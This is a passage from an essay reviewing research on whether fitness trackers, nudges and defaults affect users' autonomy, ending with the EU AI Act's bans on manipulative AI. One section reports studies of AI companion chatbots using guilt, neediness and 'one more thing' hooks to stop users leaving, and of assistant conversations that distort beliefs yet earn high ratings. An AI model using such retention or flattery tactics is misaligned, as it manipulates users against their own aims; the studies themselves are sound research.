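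A self-nudge can also work through guilt or shame. Reijula and Hertwig mention people who appoint a referee to punish them for missing their exercise, perhaps by making them wear a rival football team's shirt for a day. Someone who does this chooses the plan herself, but on the day she exercises to avoid the shirt, which is a controlled motive. Similarly, the woman might turn on the streak warning because she knows that guilt gets her moving. She would be governing herself by choosing it, even if she felt pressured every evening. But according to self-determination theory, people tend to keep up a behaviour better when their motives for it are autonomous, so she has a practical reason to choose something else.

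### Who did the choosing?

Suppose the woman sets herself a strict rule in March, but one evening in June she would rather stay on the sofa. The app carries out the decision she made in March, and it isn't obvious why that decision should count as more her own than the one she wants to make that evening.

Reijula and Hertwig discuss a similar case, in which a dieter plans to skip dessert, eats it and regrets it. Her regret might suggest that the plan was what she truly wanted, but they accept that equating people's true preferences with their long-term ones takes further argument. Misers, for example, have plenty of self-control but are no better off for it. Reijula and Hertwig also concede that a keen self-nudger might become rigid and less spontaneous. Even so, they think that failures of self-control cause more suffering than too much discipline does, and quote the economist Thomas Schelling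 to the same effect.

This may be true of people in general, but it doesn't tell us which problem this woman has. How she made each decision matters more. She has little reason in June to keep a rule she adopted in disgust after seeing a holiday photograph, particularly if she now has a sore knee. She has much more reason to keep one she thought about, and would still accept tomorrow morning, when she is only briefly reluctant to get up. An app can't easily tell these cases apart, so it should let her revisit the rule at a calm moment and not treat every change as a lapse.

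The app's menu may also have limited what users could choose. The article on one sec's website describes four levels of control, in which the app decides, the app recommends, the user picks from a menu, or the user designs everything herself. It places one sec at the highest level because users set up every part of it. Yet Haliburton and colleagues report that users picked from six kinds of pause, including a breathing exercise, a black screen and a view of their own face, with a delay of 3 to 60 seconds that starts at 6. This is closer to the third level, which the article describes as choosing "from a menu someone else wrote."

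This hardly matters for the app one sec, because its menu covers only the means. People who want to open Instagram less lose little if they can't invent their own pause. A menu of goals is more serious. In the fitness study, participants picked an ideal body type from a small set of filmed models. If they came to adopt that ideal as their own, the researchers who chose the models helped decide what they would want.

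Likewise, if the step-counting app offers 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps, the woman who picks 8,000 has chosen the number but not whether to count steps. The company could first ask what she hopes to change, but answering takes more effort, as it did for the people who tried Bonsai. She may reasonably prefer to just take the 8,000, but she then leaves part of the choice of goal to the company.

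## Whether feedback apps lower reported autonomy

A woman who lets her app set her step goal may feel helped or controlled. Employers who hand out fitness trackers usually hope that staff will feel more in charge of their health. Self-determination theory partly supports this hope, because people with trackers monitor themselves and decide how to respond to the results. It also gives a reason for doubt, because someone else usually sets the standards.

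In *Health Self-Management Applications in the Work Environment*, Bonvanie, Broekhuis and colleagues (2020) tested both predictions at a medium-sized Dutch hospital. Its managers wanted to know what effects a tracker would have before offering it to all staff.

### Four weeks with a Fitbit

The researchers invited 1,525 employees to take part, and 166 responded. After a pilot with 30 of them, the researchers randomly assigned 134 people to two groups, and 102 finished the study. Of these, 84% were women, and the average age was 46.

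All participants wore a Fitbit One for four weeks and got a weekly email. One group's email listed the past week's figures alongside general norms, such as 10,000 steps a day. The other group's email also gave advice on moving more at work, keeping up exercise and eating well. Participants knew that the hospital could not see their data. The researchers did not expect them to use the phone app, so the feedback was more like the plain score and the pre-set goal than the streak warning or the mood-timed prompt.

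Before and after the four weeks, participants rated statements about how free they felt to look after their health, on a scale from 1 to 5. Four statements were about work and three about home. The average score for home fell from 4.61 to 4.35 (p = 0.002, so chance alone would rarely produce such a large change). The average score for work rose from 3.43 to 3.53, a change that chance could easily produce (p = 0.22).

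The fall at home was modest, about what we would see if three in four people had marked one of the three statements one step lower.

### Heavier employees

Bonvanie and colleagues also used body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) as a rough indicator of health. After adjustment for earlier scores, employees with a higher index had lower scores for both work and home, but the pattern depended on which email they received. The table gives the difference in points between two employees whose index differed by 3.5, which is about 10 kg for people 1.70 m tall.

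| Weekly email | Autonomy at work | Autonomy at home |
|---|---|---|
| Figures and norms only | 0.23 lower for the heavier employee | No clear difference |
| Figures, norms and advice | No clear difference | 0.41 lower for the heavier employee |

So the advice removed the gap at work, but went with a steeper drop at home for heavier employees.

To find out why, the researchers interviewed 11 participants. A lean member of the medical staff dismissed the 10,000-step norm as "something that was once made up." Heavier colleagues took it more seriously, and some felt embarrassed or disappointed when they missed it. Several said their shifts left no time for a walk. The emailed advice suggested things they could still do at work, which may be why the gap there disappeared. Bonvanie and colleagues think the bad feelings about falling short then carried over into home life, though they admit that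 the opposite results are hard to explain.

The interviews only partly support this explanation. One heavier employee wondered whether the hospital would next expect staff to lose 20 kilograms to be good role models. Another felt terrible when colleagues on their way to the stairs commented on her waiting for the lift. These complaints are serious, but they are more about an employer and its health campaign than about a tracker or an email.

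### How far to trust the hospital results

Everyone in the study wore a tracker, so something else that happened during those four weeks could have caused the fall in reported autonomy at home. Bonvanie and colleagues point out that they could not have used a placebo tracker, because people would have noticed at once that it gave no feedback. But they could have used a waiting list, in which half the staff filled in both questionnaires and received their trackers a month later.

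The scores for home also started near the top of the scale. An employee who gave the highest possible answer to all three statements could not report feeling freer afterwards, so the study could detect a loss of autonomy at home much better than a gain.

The wording is a more interesting problem. Two of the three statements about home concern whether the employer puts pressure on people's exercise in their private time or restricts their freedom over it. Before the study, most staff probably had no reason to think the hospital was interested in their exercise at weekends. They then spent a month wearing a step counter provided through a hospital scheme, at weekends as well as at work. If they agreed a little more afterwards that their employer was pressing them to exercise, they may have been right. Someone who had bought their own Fitbit could have disliked it just as much without changing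 their answers about their employer.

The results about weight are less secure because the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect in only one direction and so reach significance more easily. With ordinary two-tailed tests, neither the overall link between weight and autonomy at work (p of about 0.09) nor the difference in that link between the two emails (p of about 0.08) would be significant at the usual 5% level. The corresponding results for home would still be significant.

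Heavier employees also reported less autonomy at home before anyone wore a tracker. The correlation was −0.28 beforehand and −0.29 afterwards, so most of the gap already existed. The researchers adjusted for earlier scores, but these predicted later scores only weakly (a correlation of 0.35), so the adjustment probably left some of the original gap in place.

The steeper drop among heavier employees who got advice is harder to dismiss, because the advice was randomly assigned. But the average body mass index was 24.5, within the normal range, so the result may depend on a few of the heaviest employees. It would be premature to stop giving heavier employees advice because of this result.

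The study makes it plausible that a tracker from an employer leaves some people feeling slightly less free at home. It is much weaker evidence about trackers people buy for themselves.

### People who use trackers by choice

Some people who chose their own trackers also feel that the devices control them. For *It's like a toxic relationship*, Humphreys, Jensen and Gluchowski (2026) interviewed 11 people in the UK who had worn trackers for between six months and seven years. One called the watch "a little tyrant on my wrist". Another had considered giving up the tracker because they felt they had almost lost their autonomy. A third checked how many calories remained before deciding what to eat in the evening.

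One participant took the watch off on late nights to keep the sleep graph looking nice. This person was protecting the score instead of their sleep, a good example of what Nguyen calls value capture.

The same interviews also contain more positive accounts. One runner, who tended to judge themselves harshly, found the recorded speeds a useful corrective. Several people enjoyed seeing that they were close to a goal. Others had learned to treat the figures with some scepticism, though one of them said this had taken time.

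These interviews can't show how common either experience is, because the participants volunteered and the interviewers specifically asked about internal conflict. On the other hand, Humphreys and colleagues spoke only to current users, so they missed anyone who had felt controlled and stopped.

Toner, Allen-Collinson and Jones (2021), in *I guess I was surprised by an app telling an adult*, found a very different attitude. They gave trackers to eight people who already exercised but had never used one, and interviewed them about wearing the device for four to six weeks. Most ignored prompts that didn't suit them. One had taken 22,000 steps in the hills and was annoyed when the device prompted him the next day to move. Another said, "I'm not walking to satisfy my watch." But one man began to doubt his sense of how well he had slept.

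Comparisons of larger groups show smaller differences. *Association between the use of fitness trackers, perfectionism, motivation and anxiety* (Huguet-López, Trujillo Barberá and López-Mora, 2026) surveyed 120 amateur athletes, 84 of whom used trackers. Users and non-users did not differ significantly on any of seven measures of motivation, including doing sport out of guilt or for outside rewards. The non-users were more perfectionist and worried more about mistakes. Trackers may reassure people, or perfectionists may avoid a device that would record their failures.

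With only 36 non-users, the study could easily have missed a difference smaller than about half a standard deviation. Anyone who had given up a tracker because it spoiled their sport would also have counted as a non-user, which could hide a harmful effect.

The largest study, *Use of Health and Well-Being Technology, Basic Psychological Needs* (Heiskari, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 8,806 adults in Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy and Poland up to three times between 2022 and 2024. People who made more use of health apps, trackers and smart rings reported slightly more frustration of their need for autonomy (β = 0.06), although the researchers had expected them to report less. One standard deviation more use went with 0.06 standard deviations more frustration, or roughly a quarter of a point on a scale from 3 to 21.

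Greater use in one year did not predict greater frustration in the next. The link between use and frustration also nearly disappeared once Heiskari and colleagues controlled for how much people liked being users of new technology. People who like this probably own more devices of all kinds, any of which could be causing the frustration.

### Apps built for one person

One experiment offers weak evidence for the opposite view. Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Interventions*, asked 300 people to choose a goal of walking more, eating better or spending less time on screens. Sixty got a standard tracking app, and a language model wrote a new app on the spot for each of the other 240. Half of the new apps drew on what participants had written about their motives, interests and daily lives. Half of the 240 participants could also ask for up to three changes.

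Among people who could not ask for changes, those with a personalised app reported more choice than those with an unpersonalised one (d = 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.70). But this comparison was exploratory, and no result for the study's main outcomes remained significant after correction for multiple tests. None of the generated apps did detectably better than the standard one on those outcomes.

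Being able to change the app had no detectable effect on how much choice people reported. On average, people who could change a personalised app reported less choice than people who could not. One possible reason is that the software rebuilt the whole app after each request, sometimes losing features that people liked. The result therefore doesn't show that people are indifferent to control.

Ahmed and colleagues also forbade the model to use breakable streaks, shaming language, comparisons with other people, or any numerical target the user had not suggested. Personalisation within those rules might well feel freer than personalisation by a company that wants people to open its app more often. The whole study also took place in a single session, so participants did not have to live with the result.

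### What the questionnaires ask about

One reason these results are hard to combine is that the questionnaires are about different things:

| Study | Example of what participants rated | Subject of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Bonvanie and colleagues | "I feel pressured by my employer" to plan exercise into private time | An employer |
| Huguet-López and colleagues | Possible reasons for taking part in their sport | A sport |
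| Heiskari and colleagues | "The new technologies intrude in my life" | New technology of any kind |
| Ahmed and colleagues | "I believe I had some choice about doing this activity" | Trying out an app in a paid study |

None of these questions measures whether a feedback app makes people feel less free to decide about their own walking, eating or sleep. Someone who loves his running watch could still agree that new technologies intrude in his life because he is thinking of his work email. In the app experiment, people who said they "had to do this" might have meant only that they wanted to be paid. Answers to the three statements about choice were also not very consistent with one another (their reliability was 0.58, and researchers usually want at least 0.7), which makes small differences harder to interpret.

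Even with better wording, autonomy scores could mislead, because a tracker can make people notice pressure that was already there. Suppose an employee has always felt vaguely guilty about sitting still, and a month with a step counter makes her realise how much this guilt affects her evenings. Her score might fall although she is no less free, and noticing the guilt may even help her deal with it. Conversely, a user who has fallen into value capture may still report feeling free.

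Questionnaires would be more informative if they named the source of the pressure. "I went for a walk because the app would have shown a bad day" and "I went because my manager might ask" describe problems with different remedies. Humphreys and colleagues also suggest questioning people repeatedly in daily life, since feelings about a tracker can change within hours. For example, the woman with 6,200 steps might feel harassed at 8 pm but grateful an hour later.

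### What might explain the differences

**Who provides the app.** An employer's involvement could explain the fall in the hospital, especially given the wording of the questions. But it can't be the whole explanation, since some people who called their trackers controlling had bought them for themselves. Institutions also don't always make people feel controlled. *Effect of an activity wristband-based intermittent teaching unit in Physical Education* (Guijarro-Romero, Mayorga-Vega and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial of activity wristbands in two Spanish high schools. *The Effectiveness of Teaching the Teacher Interventions in Improving the Physical Activity*, a review that includes this trial, reports that pupils in the wristband group came to feel more support for their autonomy. Their teachers had also been trained to give such support, which may have mattered much more than the wristbands.

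People's reasons for using an app may matter more than who supplied it. Csuka, Horvát and colleagues (2025), in *Technology use and health behavior among patients with diabetes*, surveyed 315 patients in Hungary, of whom 177 used health technology. Users who found it enjoyable or worthwhile followed their diets and exercised on more days. Those who used it because they felt pressured or cared how it looked to others followed their diets slightly less often. The survey can't show whether the enjoyment or the healthy behaviour came first, because a patient whose diet is going well has more reason to enjoy recording it.

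Everyone at the hospital got the same target of 10,000 steps, whereas Ahmed and colleagues used only targets that users had suggested themselves. Who set the norm could plausibly explain the difference between the two studies, but they differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't confirm it. The hospital interviews do suggest that a norm does little harm to people who don't take it seriously.

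The explanation with the most support is how far the user falls short of the goal. Humphreys and colleagues repeatedly heard that the same watch was encouraging on active days and stressful on slow ones. Smaller shortfalls would also help explain why people who already exercised a lot were fairly relaxed about their trackers. However, body mass index is a poor measure of falling short, since a heavy nurse may walk much further in a day than a slim accountant. Bonvanie and colleagues had everyone's step counts, so counting how often each person missed 10,000 steps would have been a more direct test.

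Some long-term users told Humphreys and colleagues that they had started using trackers for their own reasons and felt pressure later. The beginners who ignored their prompts had worn trackers for only a few weeks. But length of use may not explain the difference, because the beginners were trying out a device for a study, while the long-term users had volunteered to talk about their conflicts. The long-term users may also misremember why they first bought a tracker.

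### A trial that would settle it

Several existing trials contain parts of the right design. *Acceptability and Usability of a Theory-Driven Intervention via Email* describes a trial in which women who were overweight or obese got a tracker with supportive emails, a tracker alone, or neither. The women who got the emails walked more and felt more competent and more connected to others, but did not report significantly more autonomy. In *Deconstructing Fitbit to Specify the Effective Features in Promoting Physical Activity*, Takano, Oba and colleagues (2024) set up a pilot trial with 70 adults that separated three Fitbit features: showing people their own steps, giving them daily goals, and comparing them with others. Long trials are also possible. *Exploring boundary conditions of physical activity maintenance* uses data from a two-year trial, although even its control group wore Fitbits.

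A better trial would randomly assign people to four groups:

1. a waiting list, with no tracker for the first year;
2. a tracker that shows only the step count;
3. a tracker with a fixed goal of 10,000 steps;
4. a tracker with a goal that each person chooses and can change.

Within each tracker group, half the participants would get the device from their employer and half from an independent research team. The employer would see no data in either case. The researchers would need about 400 people in each of the four resulting groups, or 1,600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between any two groups.

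Researchers would ask participants how free they felt to make their own choices about exercise before the trial, and again after one month, six months and a year. They would ask separately about pressure from the app, the employer and the participant's own guilt, using a scale that left room for scores to rise. They would also record how often people missed their goals, and keep questioning those who stopped wearing the tracker. After a year, participants would hand back the trackers. If they had made the goal their own, many should keep walking without a step count.

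The main explanations for a loss of reported autonomy predict different results. If an outside norm causes the loss, people with the fixed goal should feel less free than people who chose their own, and the gap should be widest among those who often fall short. If being measured is enough to cause it, even people who see only a step count should report a loss. If the employer's role causes it, the loss should mostly affect people who got their trackers at work. If scores fell just as much among people on the waiting list, the trackers probably did not cause the decline at the hospital.

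## Whether users notice when influence undermines their autonomy

Researchers who ask trial participants how free they feel can only detect losses of autonomy that the participants notice. Feeling free is good evidence of freedom only if people who were less free would usually say so.

People would probably report open pressure. A woman who reads that she is about to let her team down can tell that the message is pushing her. But people may not report influence that is hidden from them. In Vancouver, 91% of the people who took the card a magician meant them to take said they had felt free to choose any card. Suppose a person is equally likely to have chosen freely or to have been steered by a magician, and that everyone who chooses freely says they felt free. When someone says they felt free, our confidence that they were free should then rise from 50% to only 52% (100 ÷ 191).

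The figure for apps could be very different. To find out, researchers would need a way to identify which users an app has influenced without asking them.

### Imagined nudges and real ones

Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2020), in *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, distinguish between how autonomous people expect to feel, how autonomous they actually feel, and how autonomous they are. They studied only expectations. In their first experiment, 455 people imagined moving into an apartment and choosing "green" amenities that would add to the rent. One group saw a list with all 14 amenities already ticked, another saw a line urging them to pick as many as possible, and a control group saw a plain list. Everyone then read an explanation of how the list worked and rated statements such as "I feel that my choice is definitely an expression of myself" from 1 to 5.

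Expected autonomy averaged 3.36 with the ticked boxes and 3.89 in each of the other groups. The ticked boxes thus lowered expected autonomy while the blunt appeal did not, which fits the view that hidden influence is worse than open influence. But the explanation of the ticked boxes also said that most people are unaware of such nudges. In a later experiment without that remark, the expected loss of autonomy was smaller, so people seem to have been reacting largely to the thought that they might not notice the nudge.

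In *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021) went on to compare imagined nudges with real ones. They asked people taking a short online survey whether they would do a version that took five minutes longer for no extra pay, and preselected the longer version for some participants.

In the largest of these experiments, half of the 1,322 participants only imagined being asked the question. Among them, those who imagined the default and read an explanation of it expected less autonomy than those who imagined a neutral question (an average of 3.69 against 3.90). Those who imagined the default without the explanation averaged 3.78, which did not differ significantly from 3.90.

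The other half made a real choice, and the default did not lower their reported autonomy, whether or not the researchers explained it. An earlier experiment with 454 people had the same result, although there the default raised the share choosing the longer survey from 45% to 61%. Wachner and colleagues call the findings good news for nudging. They think people overestimate how much a nudge will bother them, as they overestimate how much many other events will affect their feelings.

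### Two explanations that fit the data

The stakes were very low. Few people have strong feelings about five minutes of survey questions, and someone who doesn't care which option she gets has little reason to feel that anyone took the choice away from her.

The default also had no clear effect in the full sample of the largest experiment. About 43% of people chose the longer survey without a default and 49% with one, a difference that chance could explain. The default seemed to work only when the researchers excluded people who had forgotten how the question looked. This counts slightly against the idea that defaults work because people don't notice them, though people who accepted the ticked option may have been more likely to remember it.

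The lack of a significant difference also does not show that the two groups were equal. In the experiment where the default worked, it changed the choices of about 16 people in every 100, and the other 84 would have made the same choice anyway. If each of those 16 had felt a full point less autonomous on the five-point scale, the group's average would have fallen by only 0.16. With about 150 people in each group, the experiment had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting that. If each had felt half a point less autonomous, it would have missed the difference about four times in five. The larger experiment was no better able to detect such a loss, because its default changed the choices of at most a few people.

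The results may mean that nudges like this do little harm to autonomy, or that the default influenced people in a way they would object to but didn't notice. The averages would be the same in either case, because people's answers wouldn't reflect an influence they hadn't noticed.

The explained default doesn't settle the matter, even though people who know about an influence can report it. The explanation appeared together with the question, so anyone who read it could allow for the influence before choosing. Susser and colleagues would expect autonomy to survive in that situation. To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to influence people first and tell them about it afterwards.

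*Transparency and nudging* (Michaelsen, 2024) reviews some studies in which people thought worse of whoever had nudged them when they learned about the nudge after choosing. Some studies that told people beforehand found no such effect. Thinking worse of a nudger doesn't mean a person has lost autonomy, but it does suggest that people's answers can be misleadingly favourable when collected before they know about the nudge.

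### Do nudges need to be hidden?

In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudges "work best in the dark", and Yeung likewise expected that a sign explaining a cafeteria's layout would weaken the layout's effect. If they are right, a company has to choose between being open and being effective.

*Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 117 effects from 23 publications that compared the same nudge with and without a disclosure. Disclosure made nudges slightly more effective at changing behaviour (g = 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). The measure g works like d, so the average person who received a disclosure followed the nudge more closely than about 55% of those who didn't. Disclosure had no clear effect on other outcomes, such as satisfaction with the choice or a sense of threat to one's freedom.

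The small gain from disclosure may not be real. Small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and two of the corrections Bruns and colleagues tried for this bias reduced the effect to about zero, while a third raised it to 0.40. When they looked only at studies that also had a group with no nudge, disclosed and undisclosed nudges were equally effective. It is safer to conclude that disclosure doesn't usually weaken these nudges much than that it strengthens them.

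Defaults account for 88% of the pooled effects. All but two of the studies took place online or in a laboratory. The two field studies concerned food, and disclosure made almost no difference in them (g = 0.02). The pooled result is therefore fairly good evidence about pre-ticked boxes on surveys, but it offers little evidence about a prompt that an app sends because a woman is feeling low. A default could still work when disclosed, since many people take it as a recommendation, while a prompt timed to a user's mood might not.

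Michaelsen points out that disclosing a nudge doesn't make people aware of it. In several studies, only about half the participants or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about what they had just read. In one pair of experiments, about a third noticed a preselected option when nobody mentioned it, and almost 60% noticed it when a message pointed it out.

This makes it hard for a single study to show that nudges depend on people not noticing them. Suppose a default raises acceptance from 45% to 61% when a third of people notice it, and that noticing it cancels its effect. A disclosure that raised the share who notice to 60% would lower acceptance only to about 55%. A study would need roughly 900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

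Michaelsen also worries that participants may be trying to please the researchers. In most of these experiments the researcher does the nudging, and the nudge often asks for a favour, such as answering extra questions. In one disclosure, researchers told participants that by complying, "you guarantee that we will be able to accomplish our research objectives." People on survey platforms also depend on researchers to approve their work and pay them. A user of a step-counting app has no comparable reason to please the company, and might react to a similar disclosure by turning off notifications.

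At least one result goes in the other direction. In a study by Gråd and colleagues that Michaelsen reviews, people could give part of a 50-cent bonus to charity. Disclosing the default reduced the share who gave from 62% to 50%.

### People who push back

An average can also hide opposite reactions. Some people are much more prone than others to reactance, the urge to resist when they feel their freedom is threatened. Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2025), in *Nudging*, tested whether such people rebel when told about a nudge.

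In a working paper, Schütze, Spitzer and Wichardt (2023) asked 623 people how much of €10 they would give to an environmental foundation, and actually carried out one decision in ten. They preset the slider to €10 for some participants. Some of these participants also read that the amount had been preselected, based on scientific findings, to maximise donations.

On average, the disclosure did no harm. Among people who took longer than the median to decide, about 13% gave the full €10 without the disclosure and about 30% with it. Among those who decided faster, it made no difference. More reactant people were more likely to abandon the default if they took their time, whether or not they had read the disclosure, so there is little sign that disclosing the default provoked them.

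The undisclosed default also had little effect. With it, 19% of people gave everything, compared with 17% of those who had no default. The researchers measured how long people took but did not assign them to decide slowly, so the slower half may have differed in other ways, perhaps by being more careful readers. If the pattern holds for apps, a disclosure would mostly affect users who stop to think about a prompt, rather than those who act on it after a glance.

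Researchers can observe resistance without asking people how free they feel, which is an advantage over questionnaires, but resistance is a poor measure of lost autonomy. People can't resist an influence they haven't noticed, and sometimes they object to respectful suggestions. A teenager who leaves his coat at home because his mother suggested wearing it is resisting her influence, but he is not governing himself especially well.

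### When a chatbot won't let go

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. The chatbot responds to what a user says, including that she is about to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model play the user in 200 short chats on each of six apps and then say goodbye. In five of the apps, 37% of the replies to these goodbyes used guilt, neediness, curiosity hooks or similar tactics to prolong the conversation. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did.

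The researchers then tested five of these tactics. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye, and received one of six fixed replies taken from the real apps. Participants could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 different people read a short exchange ending with one of the same replies and said how they would respond as users. The table gives the average results.

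| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Seconds spent in the chat afterwards | Readers' intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral goodbye (worded differently in the two experiments) | 16 | 46 |
| It wants to say "one more thing" | 98 | 43 |
| It protests that the user is leaving already | 43 | 48 |
| It complains that it didn't get an answer | 55 | 60 |
| It says that it exists solely for the user | 42 | 70 |
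| It "grabs" the user by the arm | 63 | 74 |

The promise of one more thing kept people in the chat about six times as long as a neutral goodbye, yet readers were no more inclined to quit the app or warn others about it. A company that monitored only complaints would therefore keep the most effective tactic and drop the clumsy ones, much as the optimiser does with its messages.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing made people more curious, but they expected to enjoy continuing about as much as people who got a neutral goodbye did. Greater enjoyment therefore did not explain why people stayed, and companies may be wrong to treat time in their apps as a sign that users like them.

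Readers rated all five tactics, including the promise of one more thing, as more manipulative than the neutral reply, which suggests that users can recognise manipulation. They seem to have recognised it in that promise and not minded much. But they were judging a single exchange on a page, where a tactic is easier to notice than in the middle of a conversation. De Freitas and colleagues also did not ask the people who stayed whether they had felt free to leave.

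Their messages are more informative. The researchers read 250 of the chats in which someone continued after the companion's plea. In about three quarters, the person said again that they wanted to leave. Many were just being polite. One participant offered to talk again later that evening after the chatbot claimed to grab their arm. People who repeated that they wanted to leave were not acting on an aim they still held, which is some evidence of reduced autonomy that doesn't depend on a questionnaire.

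The evidence is limited because participants said goodbye when instructed to, not because they had somewhere to be, and most lost no more than a minute or two. Someone who looks forward to an evening chat might also be glad to stay. But the researchers inserted the line about one more thing whether or not the chatbot had anything to add, so it invited people to stay even when there might be nothing more to hear.

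### What users rate highly and what they regret

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in 1.5 million real conversations with Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic, where some of the researchers work. They searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. To protect privacy, another version of Claude read and rated each conversation from "none" to "severe". The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

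The researchers also examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three problems got a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval ratings are therefore a bad way to screen for such conversations, and a company that trained its assistant on those ratings might make the problem worse.

This doesn't show that the users had lost any autonomy, since an interaction can carry a risk without causing harm. A man who asks what to write to his sister, for example, may get good advice and be rightly pleased with it. People who want agreement also tend to like getting it, whether or not it helps them.

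Some conversations showed signs of actual harm. Users who had adopted false beliefs, such as conspiracy theories, mostly kept believing them and rated these conversations above average. Users who had sent partners or relatives messages written by the assistant often regretted it and rated these conversations well below average. A typical comment was "It wasn't me".

The study's method partly explains why people appear to notice when their actions aren't their own but not when somebody has distorted their beliefs. The software often identified harmful actions by looking for expressions of regret, so it would have missed someone who sent an inauthentic message and was happy with it. Sharma and colleagues give this as the reason for the low ratings. They could also see only what users wrote in the same conversation, and few people return to tell a chatbot that its advice later harmed them.

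Even so, users are likely to regret distorted beliefs later than messages that don't sound like them, if they regret them at all. A person can reread a message she sent yesterday and notice that it doesn't sound like her, but she can't see that a belief is false while she still holds it. A high rating at the end of a conversation is therefore very weak evidence that the conversation didn't distort her beliefs.

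### Measures that don't rely on feeling free

Asking people whether they endorse an influence once they know all about it is better than asking whether they felt free. Researchers could test this with the survey default. After people had chosen, they would tell everyone what the default was, what it was for and how many people's choices it had changed. They would then ask again which version people wanted, this time with no option preselected.

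If acceptance in the default group fell from 61% to the control group's 45% when people were asked again, the default had probably moved people to a choice they didn't stand by. If both rates stayed the same, the people moved by the default either were content with the result or wanted to seem consistent. Waiting a week before asking again would help to separate these possibilities.

An app could do the same. After a month of prompts, the company would tell the woman that it had timed them using predictions of her mood, and roughly how many extra walks she had taken as a result. It would then ask her whether to continue, with no answer preselected. To estimate the number of extra walks, it would have to skip the prompt on some randomly chosen evenings during the month.

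She might be glad of the walks and still object to the method, like the man who read about the calories in alcohol, so the company should ask her about each separately. Her approval would cover only future prompts, since she couldn't have agreed to earlier ones she didn't know about.

A user's later approval of an app's prompts can also be misleading. People like to think well of what they have done, and a user who now judges her weeks by her step count will tend to approve of anything that raised it. Recording her aims before the app starts sending prompts can therefore help. If she says in March that she wants a healthier back, she can judge the prompts in June by that aim as well as by her current ones.

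Researchers can also ask for consent in advance. In *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare*, Gerver, Banerjee and John (2024) conclude that nudges can work on people who don't consent to them and leave those people worse off. If that is true of apps, a prompt's success rate doesn't show whether users wanted it, and a company would have to find out separately.

Researchers could measure how well an influence is hidden by asking people why they acted as they did and comparing their answers with experimental results. Suppose prompts sent at low moments led to 20 more walks per 100 evenings than the same prompts sent at random times, but hardly any users mentioned their mood or the timing. The timing would then be influencing people without their knowledge, however free they said they felt. This wouldn't show that they minded, so the test is most useful when researchers also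 ask users later whether they endorse the influence.

None of these measures shows whether a user can still respond to a good reason to refuse. To test this, the app could ask users each morning whether they had a reason to rest that day, such as a sore knee. If those who said yes ignored an ordinary evening reminder but went for a walk when the reminder was timed to arrive while they felt low, the timing would be making them worse at acting on their own reasons. Researchers should plan to stop such a trial early if that happened, because participants would be walking when they had reason to rest.

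## Legal tests for manipulative design

If a trial showed that users with sore knees went walking because prompts reached them at low moments, the company might have a legal problem in the European Union as well as an ethical one. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, bans some kinds of manipulation by AI systems, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

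A regulator has to prove its case from documents, data and testimony, whereas a philosopher can stipulate what a company intended and what a user was thinking. Legal tests therefore divide manipulation into elements, some of which are easier to prove than others.

### The AI Act's two bans

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act concerns manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) concerns the exploitation of vulnerable people. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, discuss the two together, though they don't bind the courts. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from a German regulator, the conditions of the first ban are cumulative, so a practice that meets all but one of them is not banned. In outline, they are:

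1. An AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they make a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to somebody else, or is reasonably likely to.

For many feedback apps, the first condition never arises because they don't use AI. The Act doesn't treat software that only follows fixed if-then rules as AI, as Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues explain in *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), an analysis of chatbots for stroke survivors. That probably excludes the pre-set goal of 10,000 steps and a streak warning sent to everyone who is short of their goal at 8 pm. The mood-timed prompt is probably covered because it relies on a predictive model.

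**The technique.** This condition closely resembles the hidden-influence and trickery accounts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban targets systems that manipulate people without their noticing. The Commission's first draft mentioned only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament had manipulative and deceptive ones added. One of the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law, mentions techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. The law therefore doesn't require an influence to be hidden, and relentless nagging by a chatbot could in principle meet this condition.

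The word "purposefully" suggests that somebody must intend to manipulate, but the second condition can be met by either an objective or an effect, and the Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban applies even without an intention to manipulate. One way to reconcile the two is to read "purposefully manipulative" as describing what a technique is suited to do, whatever the company intended. On that reading, the optimiser's message could fall under the ban even though nobody planned how it works. This is similar to Klenk's test, which also doesn't require intention, but his test considers only how the message was selected, whereas a regulator would still have to show what the message did to people.

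**The impaired decision.** The third condition depends on what users would otherwise have decided, and companies that run experiments on their users already have much of the evidence. If prompts timed to low moods lead to more walks than the same prompts at random times, the timing led some users to go out who would otherwise have stayed in. But a useful reminder also changes what people do, so a regulator would need further evidence that the timing impaired users' decisions, such as the trial of users with sore knees.

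The law is narrower here than Susser and colleagues' account. They would call the prompt manipulative even if the woman would have gone for a walk anyway.

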